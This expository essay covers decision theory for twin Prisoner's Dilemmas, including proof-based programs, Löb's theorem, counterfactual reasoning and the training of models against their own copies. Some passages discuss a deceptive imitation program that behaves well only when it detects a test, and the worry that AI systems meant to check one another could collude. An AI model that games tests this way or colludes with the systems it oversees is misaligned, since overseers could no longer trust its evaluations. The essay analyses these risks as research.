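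In 2026 Duclaux and colleagues solved the problem for a proof system they designed to be symmetric. The system adds to PA two symbols, one for each move, and an axiom that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which is which.

1. Take any proof in the system and exchange the two symbols everywhere. The result is still a proof and has the same length. A statement therefore has a proof of at most k symbols exactly when its mirror image does.
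2. Exchanging the two moves throughout DupocBot's code, including in the statement it tries to prove, turns it into CupodBot. The same exchange turns CupodBot into DupocBot.
3. When they meet, DupocBot looks for a proof that "CupodBot cooperates with DupocBot". CupodBot looks for a proof that "DupocBot defects against CupodBot". These statements are mirror images, so either both searches succeed or both fail.
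4. If both succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect. But DupocBot is unexploitable, so this cannot happen.
5. Both searches therefore fail. DupocBot defects and gets 5, while CupodBot cooperates and gets 0.

In step 2, a statement about a program has to name it, but an ordinary numerical code for DupocBot would stay the same when the symbols were exchanged. Duclaux and colleagues therefore built names that change from one program to the other. Their result holds for every limit k, but only for proof systems with this symmetry.

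CupodBot loses because it cannot prove that DupocBot defects, even though DupocBot does. DupocBot defects only because its own proof search fails, and CupodBot cannot prove within its limit that the search will fail. If both programs had larger limits, DupocBot's search would also be longer, and CupodBot would still find no proof.

In all three matches between these programs, each program's move depends entirely on what it can prove about the other's. Two DupocBots cooperate, two CupodBots defect, and DupocBot exploits CupodBot. The outcomes differ because of what each program does when it finds no proof, not because of how strongly the programs are linked.

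Critch and colleagues warn that if an organisation cooperates unless it is sure the other side will defect, greater openness may lead both sides to defect. They recommend that organisations about to open their workings to each other first switch to a policy of cooperating once it is clear that the other side will. The analogy is loose, because people inspecting an organisation's rules and culture cannot prove what it will do the way these programs can.

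Small changes in the wording of a program's rule can also have unexpected effects. One program in the 2022 paper, CIMCIC, cooperates if it can prove that "if I cooperate, the opponent cooperates". It is unexploitable and, with a large enough limit, cooperates with its copy and with DupocBot. Another, DIMCID, defects if it can prove that "if I cooperate, the opponent defects". This seems a sensible precaution, and Critch and colleagues say in Example 5.3(a) that DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot.

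Duclaux and colleagues prove that this is wrong, using Löb's theorem rather than the exchange of symbols. In logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first half is false. A proof that DIMCID defects would therefore also prove that "if DIMCID cooperates, the opponent defects", and DIMCID would defect on finding it. This gives □D → D, where D is the statement that DIMCID defects, so by Löb's theorem DIMCID defects when its limit is large enough. The argument doesn't depend on the opponent, so DIMCID defects against every program, as DefectBot does.

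An error in a worked example suggests that people easily make mistakes in such arguments. Duclaux and colleagues checked their results in Lean, a programming language in which a small core program verifies every step of a proof. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the 159,000 lines in about two months, while the researchers designed the definitions and the statements to be proved. Readers need to trust ten definitions and Lean's standard axioms, but not the agents. About 96,000 of the lines prove that the system can verify its own proofs efficiently enough for the bounded version of Löb's theorem. The formalisation covers twelve programs, which form 78 pairings, including each program with its own copy. It settles 69 of these, and the other nine depend on the open question about proof length that also leaves the bounded PrudentBot undecided.

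## Does anything settle what the other player would have done?

A proof about a program shows what the program does. A player deciding whether to cooperate or defect will make only one of the two moves, so to compare them she also has to judge what would have happened if she had made the other move. That depends on what the other player would have done, and the decision theories first disagree about how to determine that.

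Suppose exact twins both cooperate and get 3 each, and one of them asks what she would have got by defecting. To work this out, causal decision theory holds the other twin's move fixed, evidential decision theory uses the probability of that move given her own, and logical decision theory changes the output of the computation that both twins run.

| What the twins do | What each gets | Causal estimate for the other move | Evidential estimate | Logical estimate |
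|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| **Both defect** | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The theories agree about the payoff in the second column, the only one anyone can observe, since the rest of the table describes a move that nobody made. The causal estimates at least follow from a well-understood procedure, but the other two raise difficulties even for players who are nearly or exactly alike.

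### When a program proves that cooperating pays nothing

A program that has access to its own code and its opponent's might try to settle the matter by looking for proofs of statements such as "if I cooperate, I get 3", then making the move with the best provable payoff. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains how this can go wrong in a much simpler choice, the "five-and-ten" problem. A program can take $5 or $10 and is designed to get as much money as possible. It takes the $5 if it can prove that doing so pays more, and otherwise takes the $10. If it searches for proofs for long enough, it takes the $5.

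A game against an exact copy has the same form because the moves must match, so a player gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Suppose the program looks for a proof of a statement of the form "if I defect I get x, and if I cooperate I get y", where x is larger than y. It defects if it finds one and otherwise cooperates. Let P be the statement "if I defect I get 1, and if I cooperate I get 0".

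1. Suppose P has a proof. The program finds it, sees that 1 is larger than 0, and defects.
2. Its copy does the same, so the program gets 1. The first half of P is true.
3. The program does not cooperate, so the second half of P is true as well, because it is an "if" statement with a false first half.
4. P is therefore true if it is provable, and the program can prove this much from the code.
5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. Both copies find the proof and defect.

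The proof of P gives no reason to fear that the copy would behave differently from the original and exploit it, even though 0 is what a cooperator gets from a defector. The program can also prove "if I cooperate, I get 3", which is consistent with P because the program doesn't cooperate. More reasoning wouldn't expose an error, since P is true.

Demski and Garrabrant admit that they biased the example by making the worse act the one that follows from finding a proof. A more neutral program would look for any proof about what its moves lead to, starting with the shortest, and act on the first it found. It would do well in the simple case, because the payoffs are easy to read from the code. But Vladimir Slepnev, in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), points out that finding the payoff of the better act can require a long calculation. A proof that relies on a false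 premise can skip the calculation, so it may be much shorter than one that works through it. If the calculation had ended in a low payoff, the same shortcut would have led the program to the right act for a bad reason.

Slepnev's main example is a program that accepts a proof from outside, checks it, and does whatever the proof shows to be best. An outside source can look for a proof that the worse act is best, and Löb's theorem guarantees that it will find one. Every step of that proof is valid, so the program accepts it and takes the worse act.

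### The usual patch and its cost

Vladimir Nesov suggested a patch known as "playing chicken with the universe". Before it evaluates any payoffs, the program searches for a proof that it will not make a certain move. If it finds one, it immediately makes that move. The proved statement would then be false, so no such proof can exist in a sound system. The program can therefore no longer prove that cooperating has a payoff of 0 by first proving that it won't cooperate.

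Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, shows that one class of programs needs the equivalent of Nesov's patch to guarantee the best act. These programs have a "halting oracle", an imaginary device that reveals whether a statement has a proof. For each move, a program tests the possible payoffs in a fixed order and accepts the first one it can prove. It then makes the move with the highest accepted payoff. In the game between twins, if the program tests 0 first for cooperating and 1 first for defecting, both twins defect. If it tests 5 first for both moves, both cooperate, although neither move can ever give a twin 5. A proof that the program won't cooperate would make it accept 5 as the payoff for cooperating, and it would then cooperate, so no such proof exists. Starting with the highest possible payoff thus has the same effect as Nesov's patch. Benson-Tilsen proves that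 no other order guarantees the best act for every way of assigning payoffs to moves.

The drawback is that the clause must keep the program from working out what it will do, by committing it to take any act it proves it won't take. Benson-Tilsen doubts that a program able to rewrite its own code would necessarily keep the clause. The clause is also hard to adapt to programs that use probabilities. The obvious version makes the program immediately take any act to which it assigns a probability of 0, but this might only raise that probability to an infinitesimal.

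The patch also protects a program only when the program is reasoning about itself. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, apply a method of this kind to a program that always picks the lowest of three payoffs. One can easily prove that this program never picks either of the others, and any claim about what it would get by picking them then follows. The method may therefore rank the middle option as the best. For the same reason, it could not determine what DefectBot would have got by cooperating.

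Sometimes the misleading proof doesn't even depend on first proving that the act won't happen. In *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, a program gets 5 for act 2. Act 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The program takes act 1 only if PA proves that act 1 would pay 10. Since PA is consistent, it seems clear that act 1 would have paid 10, yet PA proves that it pays 0:

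1. If the program takes act 1, PA has proved that act 1 pays 10.
2. PA can verify that the program found this proof and took act 1, so it also proves that the program gets 10, and therefore that PA is consistent.
3. By Gödel's theorem, PA proves its own consistency only if it is inconsistent.
4. So if the program takes act 1, PA is inconsistent and the program gets 0.

The program takes act 2. PA never proves that the program will avoid act 1, so nothing triggers Nesov's clause. The example was a reply to Garrabrant, who had conjectured that the lengths of proofs might show which counterfactuals are genuine.

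Experimenting may not show a program what would have happened if it had chosen differently. Demski and Garrabrant consider programs that occasionally make a random move, at moments they can't predict. These programs get real data about every move, but making a move once at random can have different consequences from making it habitually. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, a program applies to be a security guard, and the interviewer can read its code. The interviewer might not predict a single random theft, but would never hire a habitual thief.

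Twins who experiment have the same problem. Suppose each departs at random from her usual choice one time in a hundred, using her own random numbers. If both usually cooperate, defecting earns 4.96 on average and cooperating earns 2.97. If both usually defect, defecting earns 1.04 and cooperating earns 0.03. Their data support the causal estimates in both cases. If they used the same random numbers, they would always depart together, and would find that cooperating earns 3 and defecting earns 1. So they can't use the experiment to choose between the estimates, because its result depends on whether they share the source of randomness.

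### Two approximations of one theory

Functional decision theory does not rely on proofs about the player's own act, and its model is easy to draw when the other player is an exact copy. Sylvester Kollin argues in *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* (2022) that players who follow the theory but are merely similar would defect.

Nobody can apply the theory perfectly, because that would take far too much computation. Real players approximate it, probably in different ways. One might sample a few hundred possible outcomes while another uses rules of thumb. Their approximations are then two separate computations. When one player imagines her computation giving a different output, the other player's output stays the same, so defecting is better for her by 1 + q, just as it is for a causal reasoner. Two people who accept the logical argument for cooperating with a twin will therefore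 defect against each other.

Kollin's remedy is to condition on the output instead of intervening on it, while keeping the updateless part of the theory. Both players' approximations derive from the same ideal theory, so what hers recommends is evidence of what his recommends. Suppose, for example, that each approximation gives the ideal theory's answer 90% of the time, with independent errors, and that she initially thinks the ideal answer is equally likely to be either move.

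| How she evaluates her moves | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| **Intervening on her own approximation** | 1.5 | 3 |
| **Conditioning on its output** | 2.46 | 1.72 |

Conditioning favors cooperation here if both approximations are right more than about 83% of the time. But the ideal theory now has the same role as the lesson in the invented school, so a player who learns its answer should defect. Kollin says the remedy works only if nothing screens off the correlation. He also grants that players with little computing power might overlook the correlation, and that players who started from different principles might not be very correlated.

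Defenders of the logical view have several possible answers. One is that the two players might happen to use the same approximation. As in the earlier case of Alice and Bob, a player would need to give this a probability of at least 1/3. Kollin thinks the probability is far lower, because there are many ways to approximate a theory and even the slightest difference makes two approximations count as different.

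That reply depends on what counts as a difference. Kollin treats a decision theory as a table that lists an act for every situation, so two tables that differ in a single entry are different theories. A logical theorist could instead compare only the entries for this game. Perhaps both players apply the ideal theory exactly to simple problems, including this one, and approximate it elsewhere. Kollin objects that they would have to draw the line between simple and hard problems in exactly the same place. This seems too strict, since two programs can both compute 6288 + 1048 correctly even if only one can do long division. He has a better objection, which is that most real situations are too complicated for anyone to apply the theory exactly.

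Another answer is that each player could choose as if she were setting the ideal theory's output, since she knows her approximation derives from that theory. Kollin finds that this fails when both players do it. Each imagines that she is the ideal reasoner and that her opponent is an approximator who wrongly imagines that he is the ideal reasoner. She expects him to cooperate because he believes he is in a game between two ideal reasoners. The best reply to someone who will cooperate anyway is to defect, and both players reach this conclusion.

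A commenter on Kollin's post rejects the strict rule about separate computations. The commenter argues that a player adds computations to her model of the world because they help her predict what follows from her decisions, and that different players may reasonably build different models, so she may treat two good approximations as partly the same computation. That would restore cooperation, but it would also remove the rule that was supposed to determine when two players are linked. Demski and Garrabrant mention the idea that a player fully controls her exact copies and that her control falls sharply as similarity declines, but they ask how this would work. Soares and Fallenstein can model an opponent who follows the rule "do what she does 80% of the time", because the rule is defined in terms of her algorithm, but they have no general method for an opponent whose algorithm merely resembles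 hers.

### Beliefs that no observation can correct

A player who conditions on her own move doesn't have to decide which computations are the same, but she still needs a probability for the other player's move given each move she could make. Two near-copies may assign different probabilities, and there may be no fact that shows either is wrong.

Suppose Alice and Bob can read each other's programs, which are similar but too complicated for either to work out in the time available, so both rely on rules of thumb they learned by predicting other programs. Each is sure that if they defect, the other will too. Alice thinks Bob would cooperate with probability 0.2 if she did, and Bob thinks Alice would cooperate with probability 0.3 if he did. Each would need that probability to be above 1/3 to cooperate, so both defect. Their predictions about defecting were correct, but their predictions about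 cooperating are never tested. If an onlooker insisted that the right probability was 0.9, nothing that happened would count for or against that claim.

The identical learners in the work of Meulemans and colleagues also defected forever, but they were unsure whether the other player was a copy. Alice and Bob, by contrast, can know every line of both programs. Each program has only one output in this situation, and calculating it would show what Bob does, but not what he would have done if Alice's program had produced a different output.

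Experience may even push people the wrong way. Suppose Bob's figure is 0.9 instead of 0.3. He cooperates, Alice defects, and he gets 0. He has learned that he was too optimistic, and after a few such games he may defect against everyone like Alice. Alice was also wrong about what would follow from defecting, but she got even more than she expected. Her mistake therefore gives her no reason to try cooperating, and the beliefs that keep her from doing so are not tested or corrected.

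Perhaps skilled reasoners would eventually agree about what the other player would have done. Reasoners who are good at predicting programs have had to learn rules of thumb that work. If a small set of rules works best, they will all tend to learn it and make similar judgements about hypothetical cases. This is plausible for obvious cases such as exact copies, but less clear for complicated programs, because the number of hypothetical questions about them may grow much faster than the number of observations that could train anyone to answer them.

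Alice and Bob could also talk, but if Alice tells Bob that she will cooperate if he does, he learns only that her program prints that sentence. He still has to judge how her move depends on his, which was the point in dispute. They could replace their programs with FairBots, which cooperate without estimating any correlation. But each would first have to predict how the other would respond to the replacement, and they might disagree about that too. Random experiments would give them some evidence, but with the drawback the twins discovered.

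Finnveden, in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, argues that evidential reasoners will often give up some payoff to learn how strongly they are correlated. Suppose a player thinks there is a 30% chance that the other is her exact copy, and expects anyone else to defect. Without more evidence, she defects and gets 1. If both could first learn whether they are copies, she would get 3 with probability 0.3 and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.6, so the information is worth up to 0.6 to her. Gathering evidence helps when the players are unsure of a fact about each other, such as whether they run the same code, but it doesn't help Alice and Bob if they already know the code and disagree about what it implies.

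Finnveden also shows that players can have different degrees of influence over each other without either making a mistake. In one example, three people sit in a circle, and each can pay $1 to send $10 to the person on the right. Before choosing, each usually learns what the person on the right has done. Alice's choice therefore tells her little about the person on her right, whose choice she has usually seen, but a good deal about the person on her left, who can send her money. All three have a reason to pay. In a two-player game, one-sided influence would not be enough for both to cooperate, because Bob will defect if his choice is no evidence of Alice's, even if she is right to think that her choice is evidence of his.

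### What an agreed account would have to get right

Program games largely avoid these problems. A player can find out what would have happened if she had submitted CooperateBot by running her opponent's program against it. The twins have no such test, because one could replace only one twin's program with CooperateBot, which gives the causal estimate, or replace both, which gives the logical one. Demski and Garrabrant note that anyone who describes a decision problem with a space for the agent has already separated the agent from the rest of the world. With two copies, the description must also specify whether there is one space or two.

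An account that everyone accepted would settle how many spaces to leave and much of the dispute about twins. It would first have to limit what follows from a false assumption. Schwarz points out in *On Functional Decision Theory* that when mathematicians suppose something false, such as that there is a largest prime, they accept everything that follows, including contradictions. If a player reasoned this way from "my function outputs defect" when it outputs "cooperate", she could conclude that her twin would defect, that he would cooperate, or that she would win a million dollars. The account must therefore specify which truths of logic or arithmetic she should set aside. Soares and Fallenstein ask the same question and are not certain that it has a meaningful answer.

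It would also need to replace or repair the ordinary rules of probability. As Schwarz explains, a player who supposes that her function has a different output presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic, which implies that the supposition is false. Her beliefs then break the rules of probability, and it is unclear how she should calculate an expected payoff from them.

The account would then have to specify how far a change spreads. The change should reach a copy written in another programming language, but not an unrelated player who happens to make the same move. For approximations like those Kollin describes, the account would have to give a definite degree of influence, or a reason why there is none. Schwarz raises a similar question about a single player's choices. If the player's function had given a different answer to this problem, would it also have given different answers to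 others? If so, the player might cooperate here only because the same change would make her do better in another problem.

Schwarz wonders why the theory needs an impossible supposition. A player could instead suppose that she is the kind of person who defects in this situation, which is possible. But she must still decide whether her twin would then be that kind of person too. He would be if she holds fixed the fact that they are copies, in which case she should cooperate, but not if she holds fixed the facts about him, in which case she should defect.

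An account that both players could rely on would have to lead them to estimates close enough to support the same choice. Such an account may not exist. Demski and Garrabrant take seriously the possibility that there are no "correct" counterfactuals and that agents invent them, but they think this leaves unexplained why people have no trouble taking $10 rather than $5. Kollin holds that each theory is right by its own standard and that no neutral measure of success can decide between them. He starts from the judgement that a reasonable theory should recommend cooperating with a similar opponent, and prefers conditioning because it does so more reliably, so his choice of counterfactuals follows from that judgement.

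## When a player can gain by breaking the link

Suppose an exact twin would have matched whatever move a player made. The twins should then cooperate and get 3 each. But if someone owns one of the twins and secretly replaces it with DefectBot, the other twin still cooperates and the owner gets 5. Whether a linked player should cooperate is therefore a separate question from whether someone should want a linked player on their side, which depends on what else changes when they choose their player.

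| Who is choosing | What changes with the choice | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| **A twin who picks her own move** | Disputed | Disputed |
| **Someone who writes one program for both twins** | Both moves | Cooperate, for 3 each instead of 1 |
| **Someone who secretly replaces one twin** | One move | Defect, for 5 instead of 3 |
| **Someone who replaces one twin while the other can inspect it** | Depends on what the other can detect | Depends on what the other can detect |

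If two owners think alike, each may wonder whether the other is about to replace their program in the same way. The owners are then in a Twin Prisoner's Dilemma themselves, choosing programs instead of moves.

A causal reasoner who can rewrite her own code is also in the position of an owner. A comment on the online essay *Can you control the past* explains that her new code would still ignore any link that existed before the rewrite. In Newcomb's problem, she would take one box if the predictor examined her after the rewrite. If the prediction came before it, she would take both boxes, even if the predictor had foreseen the rewrite. By the same reasoning, two causal twins who could each rewrite themselves after the copying, unseen by each other, would both still defect.

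### Variants that look the same

Duclaux and colleagues prove that, under one condition, letting the programs inspect each other makes no difference. In their version of the program game, each program receives a list of probabilities for which program it is facing, rather than its opponent's code. This list depends on the program that the opponent actually submitted. A player has **undetectable deviations** if, whatever program she starts from and whatever her program learns about the opponent, she can find a program that looks the same to her opponent and makes whichever move she wants.

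If both players have undetectable deviations, and each submits a single program instead of choosing one at random, the only outcomes they can reach in equilibrium are those of the original game. The proof is short:

1. Suppose programs p and q are in equilibrium and make the moves a and b. Suppose also that player 1 would get more by answering b with a different move, x.
2. By assumption, player 1 has a program r that looks exactly like p to player 2's program, and that plays x when it receives the information p received about q.
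3. If player 1 submits r, then q receives the same information as before and still plays b.
4. Player 1 now gets the higher payoff of x against b, so p and q were not in equilibrium after all.
5. Each player's move must therefore be a best response to the other's, which makes a and b a Nash equilibrium of the original game. Every such equilibrium also carries over, as it does when programs read each other's code.

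In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation fails even if only one player has undetectable deviations. By steps 1 to 4, she defects in every equilibrium. Her opponent then defects too, because he can guarantee himself a payoff of at least 1 by playing DefectBot.

Suppose an AI agent's only information about the other player is whether they belong to the same model family, meaning that developers built both from one trained model. KinBot cooperates with members of its family and defects against everyone else. A developer could retrain a copy of KinBot to defect against everyone. This copy, FalseKin, still belongs to the family, so KinBot cooperates with it.

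| | KinBot | FalseKin |
|---|---|---|
| **KinBot** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **FalseKin** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

These are the payoffs of the original Prisoner's Dilemma. FalseKin does better against either program, so two developers who choose between them will both submit FalseKin and get 1 each. CliqueBot avoids this problem because no program can share its exact code and behave differently.

Now suppose KinBot can look more closely and recognises a FalseKin with probability d. FalseKin then expects 5 − 4d against KinBot, which is no more than 3 once d reaches 1/2. The inspection has to be better than that if KinBot sometimes rejects genuine kin. If each KinBot wrongly rejects the other with probability f, two of them expect 3 − f − f² each, and FalseKin gains nothing only if

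d ≥ (2 + f + f²) / 4.

When f is 0.1, for example, d must be at least about 0.53.

Testing an opponent's behaviour is not enough if the opponent can tell a test from the real game. Duclaux and colleagues point out that a program can behave well on every test input and still deviate on any other input. In the example, FalseKin could cooperate whenever it recognised a test. The ε-grounded FairBot avoids this weakness because it simulates its opponent on the same input the opponent receives in the real game.

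### How much the programs need to see

Players can sustain cooperation when they see each other's full code, but not when they see only a family label. Duclaux and colleagues simulated the cases in between. One of their concerns was that cooperation might be harmful, since AI systems that are supposed to check one another could collude instead.

They used eight programs, with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. Four were CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot and CupodBot. The others simulate how the opponent treats programs such as CooperateBot and DefectBot before they choose. In these simulations, each program received probabilities that favoured the programs most similar to its real opponent. In one set of simulations, two programs counted as similar if they made the same moves against the same opponents. In another, they counted as similar if their code was similar. The researchers varied two quantities:

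- **Transparency** is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removes on average. It runs from 0, when a program learns nothing, to 1, when it knows exactly which program it faces.
- **Caution** is how sure a program must be that it is facing an opponent it would cooperate with before it does so.

For each combination, they calculated the equilibria. They also simulated populations that began with random mixtures of the eight programs, in which any program that earned more than the average became more common. The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

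| Caution | Similarity of behaviour | Similarity of code |
|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| **0.6** | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| **0.7** | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| **0.8** | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| **0.9** | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| **1** | 1 | 1 |

The same thresholds determined where the populations ended up. At or above the threshold, every simulated population reached full cooperation, even though mutual defection was still an equilibrium. Below it, nearly all populations settled on mutual defection. The rest, in three narrow ranges of transparency, cycled between programs and never settled. For example, with caution at 0.8 and similarity of behaviour as the signal, every population defected at a transparency of 0.47 and cooperated at 0.48.

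Under partial transparency, DupocBot is no longer guaranteed to avoid exploitation. It can still prove how each program on its list of possible opponents would play against it, but the real opponent may not be the program to which it assigns the highest probability.

The theorem about undetectable deviations doesn't apply to these simulations, because each of the eight programs produces a different list of probabilities whenever transparency is above 0. A developer who wanted to exploit DupocBot would write a program that looked like it but defected, and nobody could add such a program to the simulations. The thresholds are therefore evidence about a fixed set of programs, and could be too low for a population in which people design imitations.

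At full transparency, even a smaller change to the set of programs made full cooperation slightly less common. With the original eight programs, all 1,000 simulated populations reached full cooperation. That share fell to 97.5% when the researchers added two programs, one that cooperates with everyone except DupocBot and one that cooperates with everyone except CupodBot.

The thresholds also depend on the open question about proof length, which affects two of the pairings. The researchers assumed that the short proofs don't exist. If they do, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but cautious programs can also cooperate in some separate ranges of low transparency, so there is no single threshold.

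### Cooperating with anyone similar enough

A player may need to know only how similar the other program is to itself, not which program it is. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2022) study games in which each player sees a single number measuring how much the two players' policies differ. They analyse these games from the viewpoint of the "principals" who choose the policies. The principals are in an ordinary strategic situation, so the analysis doesn't have to settle what a linked player should do.

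In the simplest version, each principal chooses a threshold, and her policy cooperates if the reported difference is no higher than that threshold. The reported difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and ε, drawn separately for each player. If both principals choose a threshold of ε, the gap is zero and the error never exceeds ε, so both policies always cooperate.

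Suppose one principal now lowers her threshold by a small amount δ. Her policy is stricter by δ and also responds to a gap of δ, so its chance of cooperating falls by 2δ/ε. The other policy responds to the same gap but is no stricter than before, so its chance falls by δ/ε, half as much.

Whether half is enough depends on the payoffs. Oesterheld and colleagues use games in which a player always gains 1 by defecting and G from the other player's cooperation. A player who lowers the threshold gains 2δ/ε and loses Gδ/ε, so full cooperation is an equilibrium if G is at least 2. Payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, where G is 3, meet this condition.

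With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the condition is harder to meet. Suppose both policies cooperate with probability c. If one principal lowers her own probability by 2z, the other's falls by z, and her expected payoff changes by

(3c − 2)z − 2z².

She can gain only if c is above 2/3, so matching thresholds are in equilibrium up to a cooperation rate of 2/3, where each player expects about 2.56. If both cooperated every time, one principal could get 3.125 by choosing a threshold at which her policy cooperated half the time and the other's three-quarters of the time. In a similarity equilibrium where the other player follows a change with probability 1/2, the players also cooperate two-thirds of the time.

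More noise doesn't necessarily make cooperation harder. If ε doubles, the principals can double their thresholds and get the same results as before. Cooperation depends instead on the shape of the error's distribution. If the error has no upper limit, a policy can be certain to cooperate only by ignoring the signal, and the other principal would then do better by defecting. Oesterheld and colleagues also consider payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 with errors that cluster around one most likely value. In equilibrium, both principals choose the same threshold, which is no higher than that value. If the error follows a bell curve, the policies therefore cooperate at most half the time.

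A suitable measure of difference could sustain any pair of payoffs in which each player gets more than her threat point, including very unequal ones. For example, the signal could be 0 if the principals submit exactly the policies they agreed on, and 1 otherwise. But Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that, for more natural measures, the players get equal payoffs in any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on. That theorem applies only to symmetric games in which each player's payoff is the sum of a separate amount for each player's move, so it doesn't cover payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

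To test whether learners could find the cooperative equilibria, the researchers designed a more complex Prisoner's Dilemma for neural networks. Each network had to learn one complicated mathematical function to cooperate and another to defect. Mutual cooperation was worth −1 to each player and mutual defection −5. Two networks then took turns adjusting to each other. All 26 runs that began with random networks ended at or near mutual defection. Random networks don't selectively cooperate with similar opponents, and a network gains nothing by doing so unless its opponent already does.

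The researchers then trained each network separately before the two met, rewarding it for doing well against exact copies of itself and against random networks. This taught it to cooperate when the reported difference was low and to defect when it was high. After this training, 26 of 28 pairs reached an equilibrium with some cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 was about −2.77, slightly closer to mutual cooperation than to mutual defection. The networks cooperated almost fully when they first met but lost much of that cooperation once they began adjusting to each other.

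### Ninety-nine logical agents and one causal agent

Wei Dai proposed a tournament in which 99 logical agents and one causal agent each play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma against every other agent, with no information about one another's code. In *99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament*, Yudkowsky (2016) discusses it as a challenge to the claim that an agent loses nothing by switching from causal to logical decision theory.

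The logical agents can't tell their opponents apart, so they must treat them all alike. If they cooperate, each gets 3 per game against the other 98 and 0 against the causal agent, an average of about 2.97. If they defect, each averages 1, so they cooperate. The causal agent defects against all 99 of them and averages 5.

The logical agents are right to cooperate, given that they all make the same choice. They would still cooperate even if many more entrants were causal agents. In a tournament of 100, cooperation is better for the logical agents as long as there are at least 35 of them. With exactly 35, they average 1.03 while the causal agents average 2.41.

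Yudkowsky replies by adding an agent that runs LDT-Prime, a logical algorithm slightly different from the one the other logical agents share. This agent doesn't see its choice as tied to theirs, so it defects and does as well as the causal agent. The causal agent's advantage in the tournament therefore comes from being different from the majority, not from being causal. The LDT-Prime agent would also do better than the causal agent in Newcomb's problem.

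He also argues that the tournament is unfair. Each logical agent faces 98 others that would change their moves along with its own, while the causal agent faces none. He compares this to two agents who see a $20 bill in the street. Two days earlier, a predictor would have bombed an orphanage if the logical agent's algorithm would pick up the bill. The logical agent leaves the bill. The causal agent takes it and thinks the other foolish, since the predictor has gone and the money was available to both. On the logical view, the two agents faced different consequences for the same act.

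Even so, Yudkowsky concedes that such examples technically refute the claim that logical agents succeed on a strictly larger class of fair problems, because a causal theorist would call these problems fair. He also grants that the tournament seems reasonably natural.

The charge of unfairness is reasonable if we are judging the advice each theory gives to an agent already in the tournament. It matters less to someone deciding which agent to enter, because she can choose whether her agent is linked to 99 others. Against 99 logical agents, a 100th logical agent would average 3, and LDT-Prime would average 5. LDT-Prime does to the logical agents what FalseKin does to KinBot. If all 100 designers reasoned this way and each entered a different variant, no two agents would be linked, and everyone would get 1.

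### Selection among decision theories

Selection can replace agents much as a designer would, because types that earn more leave more copies. Topper simulated a population of 10,000 that began with equal numbers of functional reasoners, agents that always cooperate, and agents that always defect. The defectors stood in for causal reasoners. The payoffs were 10, 7, 4 and 1. Before each game, each agent received a signal about its opponent's type that was correct 90% of the time. Functional reasoners cooperated only if the signal indicated another functional reasoner.

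In the first generation, the functional reasoners averaged 6.8, the defectors 6.1 and the cooperators 3.1. The functional reasoners later dominated the population. When Topper made the signal correct 60% of the time or less, the functional reasoners never found it worthwhile to cooperate, so they behaved like the defectors and had no advantage over them. They began to dominate when the signal was correct about 65% of the time.

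The functional reasoners could also overcome a nine-to-one majority of causal reasoners, but only because random mutations kept adding to the functional group. Without mutations, the ratio stayed at about nine to one. The functional reasoners began to cooperate with one another only when the two groups were about equal in size.

These results depend on the signal. Without it, the functional reasoners would be in the same position as the logical agents in the tournament. With Topper's payoffs, they would cooperate only if they made up more than half of the population. Whenever they cooperated, the defectors would earn 3 more on average and spread until cooperation stopped.

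Topper concludes that functional reasoners are invulnerable to invasion, but his simulation had no agents that sent a false signal. In a population made up almost entirely of functional reasoners, each averages 6.7, while an ordinary defector averages only 4.3 because the others usually recognise it. But a defector that sent the same signal as a functional reasoner would average 9.4, because the others would cooperate with it 90% of the time. Such an agent would spread if it could arise by mutation.

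### Training a model against its own copies

Training can also push linked players towards defection when nobody is trying to exploit anyone. In reinforcement learning, a trainer has a model attempt a task many times, grades the attempts, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, published in August 2026, reports the effects of training Kimi K2.6, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in this way on twin dilemmas.

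The researchers wrote 32 short scenarios, such as two market vendors who each decide whether to hold their price or cut it. In each prompt, they told the model that the other player was another instance of the same model with the same prompt. Half the games had payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the other half had a temptation payoff of 10 instead of 2. For each prompt, they took 16 responses and graded each by its average payoff against the other 15. They then reinforced each response according to how far its grade was above or below the group's average.

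This method rewards defection whenever the responses in a group differ. The table shows why, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

| Cooperators among the 16 | Grade of each cooperator | Grade of each defector | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **16** | 3 | – | 3 |
| **15** | 2.80 | 5 | 2.94 |
| **12** | 2.20 | 4.20 | 2.70 |
| **8** | 1.40 | 3.13 | 2.27 |
| **1** | 0 | 1.27 | 1.19 |
| **0** | – | 1 | 1 |

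If 12 of the 16 responses in a group cooperate, each cooperator scores 0.5 below the group's average and each defector 1.5 above it. Training therefore makes defection more common, and the average score falls. A group of 16 cooperators scores far better than a group of 16 defectors, but the method never compares the two because it measures each response only against its own group. When all the responses in a group make the same move, every score equals the average and training reinforces neither move.

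Training in effect grades each response by the causal standard, which holds the other 15 moves fixed. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, explains that this happens because training randomises each action separately, so for a given model, one instance's action isn't correlated with the other's. However, the commenter adds that training would favour cooperation if both twins used the same random numbers, because cooperators would then score 3 and defectors 1.

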